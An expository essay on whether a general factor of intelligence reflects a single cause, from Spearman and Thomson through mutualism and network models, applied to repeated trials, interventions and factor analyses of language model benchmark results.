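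## General intelligence in human tests: one pattern of correlations, several possible causes

The tea dippers could rank their cups before anyone had a theory of heat, provided that one property of the tea affected all eight indicators. Psychologists have made the same kind of inference about people since 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single property, general intelligence. Latent-variable models began as support for that claim. The claim is still disputed because several different causes would produce the same correlations.

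### Spearman's inference

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's intelligence with how finely they could distinguish tones, shades and weights. He tested the 24 oldest children at a village school. He used three rankings of their intelligence, one of cleverness in school and two of common sense, which he got by interviewing the two oldest children about the rest. The average correlation was 0.55 among the three rankings, 0.25 among the three sensory tests, and 0.38 between the rankings and the sensory tests.

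Measurement error makes correlations smaller. To correct for this, Spearman divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25. The result, slightly above 1, estimates the correlation between whatever the three rankings share and whatever the three sensory tests share. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the excess must be due to chance. A different method gave 1.04 and 0.96, which average 1, and Spearman concluded that the two common elements were the same. But he relied on very few children, and if the sensory tests had correlated at 0.35 with one another rather than 0.25, the answer would have been about 0.87.

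He concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". He deliberately left open what the function was, and remarked that scientists also measure electricity without knowing its real nature.

Spearman found further evidence at a preparatory school. For 22 boys who took music lessons, he correlated their ranks in Classics, French, English, mathematics, telling tones apart, and music. Each of the other five correlated most strongly with Classics, and the correlations fell almost steadily down the list to music. He called this pattern a hierarchy. A single common function would explain it if success in Classics depended on that function most and success in music least. He estimated that general intelligence correlated 0.99 with Classics and 0.70 with music.

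Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, used a sharper test for a general factor, the tetrad difference. For four tests, one such difference is

r12 × r34 − r13 × r24

where r12 is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. In the model with one latent variable this difference is zero, because both products equal all four loadings multiplied together. So does the remaining product, r14 × r23. In the 1904 figures for Classics, English, tones and music, the three products are 0.312, 0.337 and 0.340, so no tetrad difference is larger than 0.03.

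The pattern breaks down for tests that are very similar. When Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, his correction gave 0.86 instead of 1, so the exercises in each language shared something specific to that language. He therefore limited his claim to activities that were not too much alike. This limit is reasonable, but it means a table of correlations may show a single factor partly because the investigator left out similar tests.

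### Thomson's dice

Spearman illustrated correlation with an example from finance. Changes in A's wealth will correlate with changes in B's if both own shares in the same stock. But suppose A and B both own railway shares, B and C mining shares, and A and C brewery shares. All three fortunes will then be correlated, although there is no stock that all three own.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used 145 dice to build ten imaginary mental tests on this principle. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five, so there was no general factor. Tests d and e, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

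Thomson and his students threw the 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. They then applied the criterion Spearman was using at the time, under which the columns of the correlation table should correlate with each other at 1 if there is a general factor. After Spearman's correction for chance errors, the average correlation between columns was 1.04.

Spearman had argued that factors common to only some tests could not produce a hierarchy, but he had assumed that these factors did not overlap. Thomson calculated that an investigator would need more than 1,000 test-takers to begin to distinguish his table from one with a real general factor. Spearman complained that the arrangement of the dice was not random. Thomson agreed, but answered that the arrangement would still wrongly pass the criterion. He concluded only that the correlations could not settle whether general ability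 was real.

In later versions Thomson dropped the special arrangement and let each test draw its elements at random. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a critical account of the dispute, sets out the mathematics. Suppose that the mind contains a large number N of independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and that test i uses a share p_i of them. Tests i and j then have N p_i p_j elements in common on average. If a test score is the sum of the strengths of the elements used, and all elements count equally, the expected correlation is

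r_ij = N p_i p_j / √(N p_i × N p_j) = √(p_i p_j)

Take 1,000 elements and four tests with shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25.

| Tests | Elements in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 314 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 230 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 160 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 176 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 123 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | 0.30 |

A general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the square roots of the shares, would give the same six correlations. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168, so every tetrad difference is exactly zero. (In any one random draw the overlaps would differ a little from these averages, and the tetrad differences would only be close to zero.)

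This calculation assumes no general ability. About 28 of the 1,000 elements would belong to all four tests by chance, but they would contribute only 0.05 of the 0.56 correlation between tests 1 and 2. With more tests, the number of elements common to all of them would soon fall to zero.

Tredoux objects that the elements are just general ability cut into pieces, because any of them can contribute to any test. The objection is partly right. If we add up the strengths of all 1,000 elements in each person, the total correlates with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and among people with the same total, results on one test no longer help to predict results on another. The total therefore has the same statistical relationship to the tests as the latent variable in the one-factor model.

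About 157 of the elements belong to test 1 alone. Strengthening those would raise a person's total and their result on test 1, but not their results on the other three tests. By contrast, if a single ability contributed to all four results, anything that raised that ability would raise all four.

Tredoux is also right that chance alone does not make tetrad differences vanish, contrary to Thomson's frequent claim. The tests must also draw independently from one pool. Suppose tests 1 and 2 are both about words and share 400 elements instead of 314. Their correlation rises to 0.71, and one tetrad difference becomes 0.71 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35, or about 0.05. A table with such differences would count against both Thomson's random draws and Spearman's single factor. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) worked out how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model to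 real results. They describe Thomson's and Spearman's models as statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

Critics have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues report three objections to the sampling model from the psychologists Jensen and Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, though one would expect them to use few elements. Some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate more strongly than some that look alike, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. And brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the model seems to predict a general loss. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas,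 Kan and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are well established.

The objections also count less against a sampling model with more structure. Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, replaces Thomson's uniform pool with two kinds of process. Executive processes, such as controlling attention, are used in many kinds of tests, while other processes are used in only one domain, such as language. Tests from different domains correlate because they share executive processes, and tests from the same domain correlate more strongly because they also share domain-specific ones. This would explain the stronger correlation between Spearman's Latin and French exercises. In this theory too, the general factor results from the overlap and is not an ability that anyone uses.

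### Abilities that help one another grow

In the sampling models, tests correlate because they share ingredients. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) explain the correlations without even shared ingredients. They compare the mind to a lake. A survey of many lakes might show that those with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plant, and factor analysis might then yield a general factor of lake quality. That factor could arise without a single cause, because clean water, plants and fish can support one another.

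Abilities may do the same as a child grows up. A better short-term memory helps a child to work out better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The mutualism model describes this with an equation from population biology. If x_i is the level of ability i, its rate of growth is

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + (a_i x_i/K_i) × Σ M_ij x_j

The term before the plus sign describes an ability growing by itself. It grows at a speed set by a_i and levels off at K_i, a limit that depends on the person's genes and environment. The other term adds the help it gets from each other ability j, with M_ij for the strength of the help. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

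x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

An adult's level of each ability is that ability's own limit plus what the other abilities add to it. With four abilities, limits of 10 and every M equal to 0.2, each ability ends at 25, because 10 + 0.2 × 75 = 25. If a person's limit for memory is 12 instead of 10, memory ends at 27.5 and the other three abilities end at about 25.8, although their own limits are unchanged.

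If the four limits vary independently and by the same amount across people, every pair of abilities will correlate at 0.67. A factor analyst would find tetrad differences of zero and a general factor with a loading of 0.82 on each ability. But the model contains no general ability and, unlike Thomson's, no shared elements. More generally, as van der Maas and colleagues noted in 2017, a mutualism model in which all abilities help one another equally implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

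In the mutualism model, abilities help each other develop, but the correlations can stay positive even if some of these effects are weak, absent or negative. This matters because training one ability usually improves others only a little, and mostly closely related ones. The psychologist Gignac has objected that the general factor is stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should build up during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong. Whoever is right, data on how the correlations change during childhood are better evidence than correlations among adults, because the mutualism and general-factor models predict different changes.

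*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) argues that if mutualism is correct, it is useless to search for a basis of general intelligence in the genes or the brain. The general factor would be an index, like a measure of the state of the economy. Each ability would still have its own biological limits, but nothing in the person would correspond to the factor. Researchers who believe in a single cause have proposed mental energy, brain size, working memory and speed of processing, among others, but none has won general acceptance.

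### A network that gives the same results as a Rasch model

The same problem arises for items that people pass or fail, and so for item response theory. In a hypothetical test of three items, there is no underlying ability, but being able to do one item helps with the others. A person's chance of being able to do a given item is 27 per cent if they can do neither of the other two, 50 per cent if they can do one of them, and 73 per cent if they can do both. If these rules hold throughout a population, about 24 per cent of people can do all three items, about 24 per cent can do none, and just under 9 per cent show each of the other six patterns.

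A Rasch model gives exactly the same percentages. In the network, the probability of a pattern with s passes is proportional to e^(s²/2 − 1.5s). If θ follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of e^(sθ) is e^(s²/2). The probability is therefore proportional to the average of e^(s(θ − 1.5)), which is the product of the numerators in the Rasch formula for s passes on items of difficulty 1.5. The denominators only change the distribution of ability, which is no longer quite a bell curve and has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of just under 1.5. Someone who saw only the results could not tell whether they came from three items that support one another or from one ability.

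In 2018, Epskamp, Maris, Waldorp and Borsboom described equivalences of this kind for a family of networks that physicists first used to describe magnets. A network with the same positive link between every pair of items corresponds to a Rasch model, however many items it has. Less regular networks generally correspond to models with several latent variables.

The two accounts predict different results once someone intervenes. Under both, 50 per cent of all people pass item 2, as do 65 per cent of those who pass item 1. Suppose a teacher drills everyone in item 1 until they can do it. If the network account is true and people's command of the other items has time to respond, the share of people who pass item 2 will rise to 65 per cent. If the results come from a single ability and the drill doesn't improve that ability, the share will stay at 50 per cent.

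### What good and bad fit can show

If two models imply the same results, no amount of those results can favour one over the other, so good fit cannot establish a common cause. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) point out in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* that bad fit is more informative. A single common cause with linear effects requires tetrad differences of zero, so if they are clearly not zero in a large sample, that hypothesis is false. A common cause may still exist, because the data reject only the claim that nothing else links the tests. An investigator can always add another factor or a direct link between two tests and fit the model again.

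A model can fit test data well even when no ability produced them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), cite a demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and counted heads as correct answers. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the model fits by assigning everyone the same ability. An analyst could check whether people with many heads on half of the coins also tended to have many on the other half, and would find that they did not. Intelligence tests pass this check easily, so something systematic lies behind the scores, but whether it is one thing remains an open question.

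Correlations also don't show whether the latent variable comes in degrees. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof that a model with two distinct types of people can produce the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with one continuous ability. By the same result, a model with six types of person could fit these statistics as well as a model with five continuous personality factors. Treating a factor score as the degree of a disposition therefore adds an assumption that the correlations do not test.

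An experiment would help, but it is hard to intervene on human intelligence. Van Bork and colleagues observe that alcohol, which lowers people's test results, might do so by lowering intelligence or by interfering with each test directly. The experimenter cannot check which, because intelligence can be observed only through the tests. It is easier to intervene on a single test, as in the drill example. The other results should then stay the same if the results have a common cause, but change if the tested abilities affect one another.

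### Summary or cause?

Some psychologists therefore give up causal claims about the general factor. In 2016, Jonas and Markon defended a descriptive reading, on which a general factor is "just a convenient way of summarizing patterns of observed relationships" (quoted by van Bork and colleagues). They argue that many different processes can produce correlations that fit the model, so its form cannot settle questions about causes. Thomson came close to this view in 1950, when he suggested that the dispute would disappear if everyone admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index.

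Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists' use of the model would make no sense if the latent variable were only a weighted sum of results. Every set of tests would have a different latent variable, so adaptive testing, which gives different people different questions to measure the same ability, would be impossible. Their other main argument concerns error. If John scores higher than Jane, psychologists can use the theory to calculate the chance that this ordering is wrong. But it can be wrong only if John and Jane really do stand in some order apart from their scores.

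Neither argument proves that there is a common cause. A defender of the descriptive reading can say that John and Jane's real order is the order in which they would finish on a very long series of similar tests, and that a short test may get it wrong. The analyst can then be mistaken about the order without assuming anything about why the tests correlate. This reading also accounts for adaptive testing, since different questions can be samples from the same series. Borsboom and colleagues say they have shown only that a realist interpretation is the natural one, not that it is the only one. They also restrict their causal claim to differences between people, and deny that the model shows what produces any one person's answers.

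Van Bork and colleagues give three arguments for the causal reading, which they recommend only where there is independent reason to suspect a common cause. The first is that it addresses what researchers want to know. For example, in 2014 Caspi and colleagues found a general factor across ten common mental disorders. If that factor causes the disorders, it explains why people who have one often have another, and other researchers can look for it. If it is only shared variance, the finding is that the disorders are correlated, which was already known. This argument shows why a causal hypothesis would be useful, but not that it is true.

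Next they ask why factor analysts keep only what the tests share. Their example is healthy eating, which a questionnaire might measure by asking about vegetables and sugar. One person might eat vegetables because they have a large garden, and another might avoid sugar because their parents were strict. Both habits are part of healthy eating whether or not they are correlated, so a score based only on what the answers share would leave out much of what the researcher meant to measure. But if the answers have a common cause, its influence will be in the part they share, which is a good reason to keep only that part.

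Their remaining argument is that a common cause gives a reason to expect local independence, but a summary does not. Principal component analysis summarizes results well without assuming local independence, so they ask why anyone who wants only a summary should use factor analysis.

A fair reply to both arguments is that someone may want a summary to help predict how people will do on further tests. Features peculiar to the old tests are unlikely to help with that, so it makes sense to concentrate on what the tests share. Local independence is useful for the same reason, because when it holds, the latent variable contains all the information that one test provides about another. The descriptive reading can therefore justify factor analysis, but only by adding the assumption that new tests will be related to the old ones as the old ones are to one another, which a summary does not guarantee.

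Van Bork and colleagues criticize researchers who treat a score from factor analysis as a measurement of a psychological property. They exempt researchers who use factor analysis only for data reduction, which replaces many variables with a few. For example, they say a school can use a general intelligence score to predict which pupils will do well without settling whether general intelligence exists.

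### Whether a summary has to explain anything

If the general factor is only a summary of the correlations among test results, it cannot explain them, and saying that the results correlate because of the general factor is circular. In the same way, a price index rises when bread, fuel and rent become more expensive, but the rise in the index does not cause the rise in the price of bread.

For many purposes, the school can use its scores without explaining the correlations between the tests, as long as new pupils resemble the old ones and nobody interferes with how the results come about. Coaching pupils for one of the tests would be such an interference. If the correlations have a single common cause, coaching that improves only the results on that test makes the score less accurate, because the results no longer reflect general ability in the same way. Under mutualism, the coaching may also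 improve the pupils' other abilities, and part of the rise in the score would be real. The original correlations are the same in both cases, so the school cannot use them to decide how to interpret the higher scores.

However, a score can measure a disposition without having a single common cause. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson hold that a disposition needs some causal basis, and the basis may have many parts. In Thomson's model, a person's total strength over the 1,000 elements is a property of that person, and people with a higher total would on average do better on a new test that drew elements at random from the pool. That counts as a disposition, and the general factor score estimates it. But a new test might draw mainly on elements in which a particular person is weak. To predict that, a psychologist would need to know which elements the test uses and how strong the person is in them.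 The score does not show this, because two people with the same score can differ in those elements.

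## Repeated trials and interventions on a single AI system

AI systems with the same score can also have different strengths, which makes it harder to interpret a score as a disposition. A disposition belongs to one system, but researchers estimate a latent variable from differences between many systems. When an IRT model assigns a system a 70 per cent chance of passing an item, that figure could describe the system itself or only the group of systems with the same score.

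### Two meanings of a 70 per cent chance

Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguishes two interpretations of the probability in an IRT model. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary man, John, whose intelligence is far below average and who has a 0.70 probability of correctly completing "2 + 2 = ...". On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, the probability belongs to John, who would get the item right about 70 per cent of the time if he could attempt it repeatedly under the same conditions. On the sampling interpretation, the probability belongs to the population of people with John's level of intelligence. Perhaps 70 per cent of them would always get the item right and the rest would always get it wrong. The only random step is then the selection of a person from that population, and John himself may be certain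 to fail.

Rasch held the stochastic view. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, he first assumes that each encounter between a subject and an item has some probability of producing a correct answer. Classical test theory, an older method, also relies on imagined repetition. It defines a person's true score as the average result over independent repetitions of the same test with the same person, as Sijtsma and Junker (2006) explain in *Item Response Theory*.

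If 100 people with John's score each attempt the item once, both interpretations predict about 70 correct answers. A second attempt would distinguish the two interpretations. If everyone has a 70 per cent chance each time, about 49 people will answer correctly both times, 42 once and 9 neither time. If 70 people always answer correctly and 30 never do, nobody will answer correctly exactly once.

To apply a model that holds across people to one person, a psychologist has to assume that it also holds within each person, an assumption statisticians call local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues cite work by Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showing that this assumption does not follow from the rest of the model. They add that nobody can test it in people, because a person remembers the first attempt and would have to be brainwashed between trials. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as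 well as humans* (2025) left repeated items out of its surveys because people's answers to them also depend on motivation, fatigue and whether they take the repetition for a mistake.

### Does a cause of differences act within one person?

This gap is one reason Borsboom and colleagues restrict their causal claim to differences between people. The model does not support the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers, because in the model his intelligence is a constant, and a cause has to be able to vary with its effect. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A full account of what he did would mention perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

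A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that this holds for intelligence, and a model's good fit to population data doesn't make it likely. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Molenaar and others in which some simulated people followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the population very well, even when most individuals had a different structure.

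The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that this separation cannot hold. Weinberger argues that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and so in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in general intelligence cause differences in test results must therefore accept that John's results would change if someone changed his intelligence. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) describes this objection and replies to it.

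Borsboom answers that a latent variable records only a person's position relative to other people. Suppose John's score is 1. An intervention could lower it to 0 by acting on his brain, or by raising everyone else until the average reached John's current level. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France by finishing first, but he would have finished second if he had cycled more slowly or if someone else had cycled faster. A causal statement about Nibali's position can therefore be true without any change in how he rode.

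This reply shows that a purely between-person reading is consistent, but Borsboom calls that reading unsatisfying and says it cannot support the search for genes for intelligence or for the neural basis of personality. He does not discuss dispositions, but his reply is open to the objection that Voudouris and colleagues make to scores that depend on the comparison group. If John's score can fall from 1 to 0 while John stays the same, the score is not the degree of one of his dispositions. So anyone who calls such a score a measurement of a disposition needs Weinberger's stronger claim, that changing the property in one system would change that system's results.

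### Running the same model again

A tester can easily keep a language model from remembering earlier trials by starting each one from an empty context. The model's parameters also stay the same throughout. Its answers still vary because it picks words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls.

Trials can be dependent even when each starts with an empty context. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that separate requests can share caches, retrieved documents or the route by which the company serves them, and that earlier answers in a conversation affect later ones. If 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations of 20 answers each, and answers within a conversation correlate at 0.2, the usual formula for clustered data implies that they contain about as much information as 417 independent answers. Answers to different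 items can also be dependent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes that a model without memory can still do well on two items for a shared reason that its ability score doesn't capture, such as a narrow trick that works on both.

Several recent studies have repeated whole benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports running each model three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90 per cent of the results varied by less than 1 point. But a model's total score can be stable even if its answers to individual questions change a lot between runs. If a model had a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 10,000 independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be only about half a point. With 100 questions it would be 4.6 points. The most variable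 benchmarks for the Jais models tended to be small, and on one with 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

Shorter tests are more informative about whether single answers are stable across runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran its tasks five times on each of ten models. On the 28 main tasks, the mean score (from 0 to 1) had an average standard deviation of 0.013 across runs. If every task had been an independent pass or fail with a 70 per cent chance of passing, the standard deviation would have been 0.087. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, but most individual outcomes were stable.

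Some tasks do not typically produce stable outcomes. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had three AI models mark 291 exam criteria five times each. Most of the variation in marks was between criteria rather than between runs, with intraclass correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, but the models repeated their marks exactly on only 36 to 50 per cent of the criteria.

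In such cases, the chance of each answer stays the same. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) analysed 50 responses from one model, Qwen3-8B, to every item in six benchmarks. It split the responses into two halves and compared how often the model answered each item correctly. The rank correlation between the halves was at least 0.85 on every benchmark. An item's pass rate is therefore repeatable for this model under these settings. The stochastic subject interpretation requires this repeatability, which psychologists cannot establish for John.

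Holland's distinction also implies that the sampling settings matter, a consequence missing from all of these studies. Suppose 100 models with the same score each give the correct one-word answer a probability of 0.7. With ordinary sampling, about 70 of them pass. With greedy decoding, in which a model always gives its most probable word, all 100 pass. Suppose instead that 70 of the models are almost certain of the right word and 30 are almost certain of a wrong one. About 70 then pass under either setting. Under ordinary sampling, a table with one attempt per model looks the same in both cases, so any description of what a model is disposed to do has to include the temperature among the circumstances.

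### Do fitted probabilities match a model's own pass rates?

Local homogeneity requires an AI system's pass rate to be repeatable and to equal the probability that the statistical model gives it. Researchers can compare the two directly. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, ran nine open-weight models 40 times on every item and fitted a Rasch model to the counts. The items tested refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following writing instructions with constraints, and resisting a user's pressure to agree. They chose 40 trials because one attempt cannot distinguish a model's randomness from a failure of the Rasch formula.

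For each model, Wang and colleagues searched for items that it passed about half the time and compared its observed pass rates on them with the rates the Rasch model predicted. The root-mean-square error ranged from 0.14 to 0.34 across the 36 combinations of model and task, with a median of about 0.20. With 40 trials, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.08. They do not separate this chance error from the error in the Rasch model's predictions, but removing it from the median leaves roughly 0.18. So for an item that a model really passes half the time, the fitted probability might well be 32 or 68 per cent. The match would probably be worse on new items, because these same results were used to fit the Rasch model. It would be better on items that a model nearly always passes or fails, where there is less room for error.

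On this evidence, local homogeneity is a poor approximation for single items, but the same Rasch scale orders models well. The search found harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. Wang and colleagues also re-estimated each model's ability using item difficulties estimated from only the other eight models, and no ability estimate changed by more than 0.082 units.

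*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Abilities estimated from two halves of its data correlated at 0.995, but the item response model's predicted rates correlated with the observed rates at only 0.80, with a typical error of 0.136. A score can thus be highly reproducible even when the probabilities it implies for particular items are quite inaccurate.

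A model's estimated ability can depend on which items are used to test it. Wang and colleagues tested how well Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model outside the nine used for calibration, resists pressure to agree. They estimated its ability at 2.35 (standard error 0.04) using 50 new items and the calibrated items that an adaptive test had selected. Using the same 50 and all the calibrated items, they estimated it at 2.96 (standard error 0.02). In a Rasch model, the choice of items should make no difference beyond chance, so the difficulties estimated from the nine models evidently do not hold for this one.

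Researchers can also compare the two kinds of probability without repeated trials when a model outputs a probability for each answer option. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits such probabilities and ordinary right-or-wrong results on a single scale. Of the 135 anatomy questions in MMLU, 39 had an estimated discrimination of zero. On those questions, the fitted formula gives every model the same chance of answering correctly, whatever probability the model assigns to the right answer.

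*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) identifies one source of such mismatches. Standard models imply that a system with higher ability has a better chance on every item. The paper relaxes this by giving each system and each item a position in a shared space, so that a system does better on items close to it than its ability alone would predict. This should improve the fit, but the positions are also estimated from passes and failures, so they show which items a system is unexpectedly good at but not what those items demand.

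Another limit of repeated trials is that they reveal probabilities but cannot show whether a model's ability affects its results. The model's parameters, and therefore its ability, do not change between trials. Borsboom and colleagues call a psychological trait "locally irrelevant" if it is so stable that one person's repeated results differ only by chance. Such a trait can explain differences between people, but not variation within one person. They were writing about people, but a language model with fixed parameters and a cleared context fits the description almost by design. Testing whether its ability has an effect requires changing the model.

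### The proportionality test

Psychologists have tried something similar by training people in one component of intelligence, usually working memory or processing speed. Protzko (2016) argues that such training is as useful for testing theories of how abilities are organised as for raising intelligence. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) provides an exact prediction to test.

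They start from the equation with one latent variable, η. Good fit to it leaves open what happens when something outside the tests changes. They call the model structural if two further things are true: outside influences reach the results only through η, and the results themselves have no effects on anything else. Under a structural model, an intervention can move the average result on test i only by moving the average of η, so

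shift in X_i = λ_i × (shift in η)

Suppose a coding test has a loading of 0.8, a law test has a loading of 0.4, and a new training method raises η by 0.5. The coding result should then rise by 0.4 standard deviations and the law result by 0.2. We can't observe the shift in η, but we can estimate it by dividing each rise by its loading and check that the two estimates agree, as they do here at 0.5. If the coding result rises by 0.4 and the law result doesn't change, the estimates are 0.5 and 0, and the structural model is false.

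The rule applies to any comparison between groups, whether or not the groups come from an experiment. A correlation that arises from some third factor must also respect the proportions. Researchers can run the test without knowing the loadings if they have at least three groups. For example, if a short course of training raises coding by 0.4 and law by 0.2, a longer one that raises coding by 0.8 must raise law by 0.4.

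VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to answers from 12,135 people to a widely used life satisfaction questionnaire. Its five statements seem to share a single factor. In an earlier analysis, people who agreed more with any one of four statements were less likely to die over the next four years, with risk ratios from 0.72 to 0.85. The ratio was 0.98 for the fifth statement, which is about wanting to change almost nothing if one could live again. The test rejected the structural model (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). They do not think this makes the questionnaire a bad one, since it still summarises several things that matter, but no single quantity called life satisfaction accounts for how all five answers relate to survival.

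### What passing and failing would mean

If the results don't move together after an intervention, this may show only that the intervention bypassed the latent variable. For example, if the answers to the coding test leak into a model's training data, its coding result will rise but its law result won't. This refutes the strict structural model, on which nothing can affect the results except through η, but not the weaker claim that one ability is among the causes of both results. A defender of the weaker claim can always say that the training bypassed the ability, so the test provides little evidence against that claim unless there is some independent reason to think it didn't.

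VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also say that if many different treatments and outcomes all respected the proportions, this would be evidence for a structural model but not proof. Thomson's model of many independent elements, which they do not discuss, gives a reason for that caution. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and two tests that use 64 and 16 per cent of them, which gives loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. If training strengthens every element by 0.016 of its standard deviation, the test results rise by about 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations, in exactly the proportion that a single common cause would predict.

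Training that affects only one skill gives better evidence about whether a model has one ability or many. In the mutualism example, raising the limit for memory increased memory about three times as much as the other abilities. All four abilities have equal loadings, so a single common cause would have raised them equally. A general increase in training tends to improve everything, so it seems to be weak evidence on this question. Saved copies of a model from successive stages of training, known as checkpoints, would be more useful if the developer had changed what the model was learning between stages.

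With repeated trials, researchers can run the test on a single system, item by item, although VanderWeele and Vansteelandt do not propose this extension. In a Rasch model, anything that acts only through ability must change the log-odds of passing by the same amount on every item. If ability rises by 1, pass rates of 27, 50 and 73 per cent should rise to 50, 73 and 88 per cent. With 400 trials of an item that the system passes about half the time, the standard error of the log-odds is only about 0.1. A developer could fine-tune copies of one model on different skills, run each copy a few hundred times on the same items, and see which items' log-odds changed together.

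Two of the models studied by Wang and colleagues illustrate such a comparison. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by training phi-4 further on reasoning problems. Wang and colleagues estimated the abilities of both models on all four kinds of task, using every calibrated item.

| Task | phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 2.19 | 1.78 | −0.41 |
| Answering harmless requests | −0.25 | −1.18 | −0.93 |
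| Following constrained instructions | −0.83 | 0.37 | +1.20 |
| Resisting pressure to agree | 1.35 | 3.13 | +1.78 |

Wang and colleagues treat each kind of task as a separate scale and do not apply the proportionality test. But if the training had affected all four results only through one general factor with positive loadings, the results would all have changed in the same direction, and they did not. This is weak evidence about general ability, because only following instructions is clearly a capability, while the other tasks mostly reflect how a model tends to behave. The comparison also involves only one pair, and the further training may have changed several things at once. It does show that two scores from the same system can move in opposite directions when a developer changes it, which someone who had seen only the scores of different systems might not have expected.

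VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also warn that an intervention can change the factor structure itself once enough people receive it. For example, if four tests each have a loading of 0.7 on a single factor, every correlation is 0.49 and every tetrad difference is zero. If half of all developers then adopt a training method that adds one standard deviation to coding and mathematics scores and nothing to the other two, the correlation between coding and mathematics rises to 0.59, their correlations with the other tests fall to 0.44, and one tetrad difference becomes about 0.10. The single factor no longer fits, even though the models that did not receive the training have not changed.

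## General factors found in language model leaderboards

Spearman's method needs results from many test-takers, and until about 2023 there were too few capable language models to provide them. Since then, several organisations have run large numbers of models on the same benchmarks and published the results as leaderboards. Researchers who analyse them usually find that models that do well on one test also do well on the others. They disagree about how many factors account for this, and about whether the largest factor reflects anything more than how big or how new a model is.

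### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made what they believed to be the first such analysis. They used the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They had no theory of how many abilities to expect, so they chose the number of factors using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, and arrived at three. They interpreted these as comprehension (for example, summarizing news articles), reasoning (for example, solving mathematics problems) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance.

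The comprehension, language modelling and reasoning factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, which is compatible with a general factor above them. If a single general factor caused those correlations, its loading would be 0.43 on language modelling, 0.51 on reasoning and almost exactly 1 on comprehension, so it would be hard to tell apart from comprehension. But with only 29 models, the correlations are very uncertain, and the lowest could be zero.

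The three-factor model also fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard index that runs from 0 to 1, where 0.90 is the conventional minimum. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, and a Bayesian method better suited to small samples gave much the same three factors.

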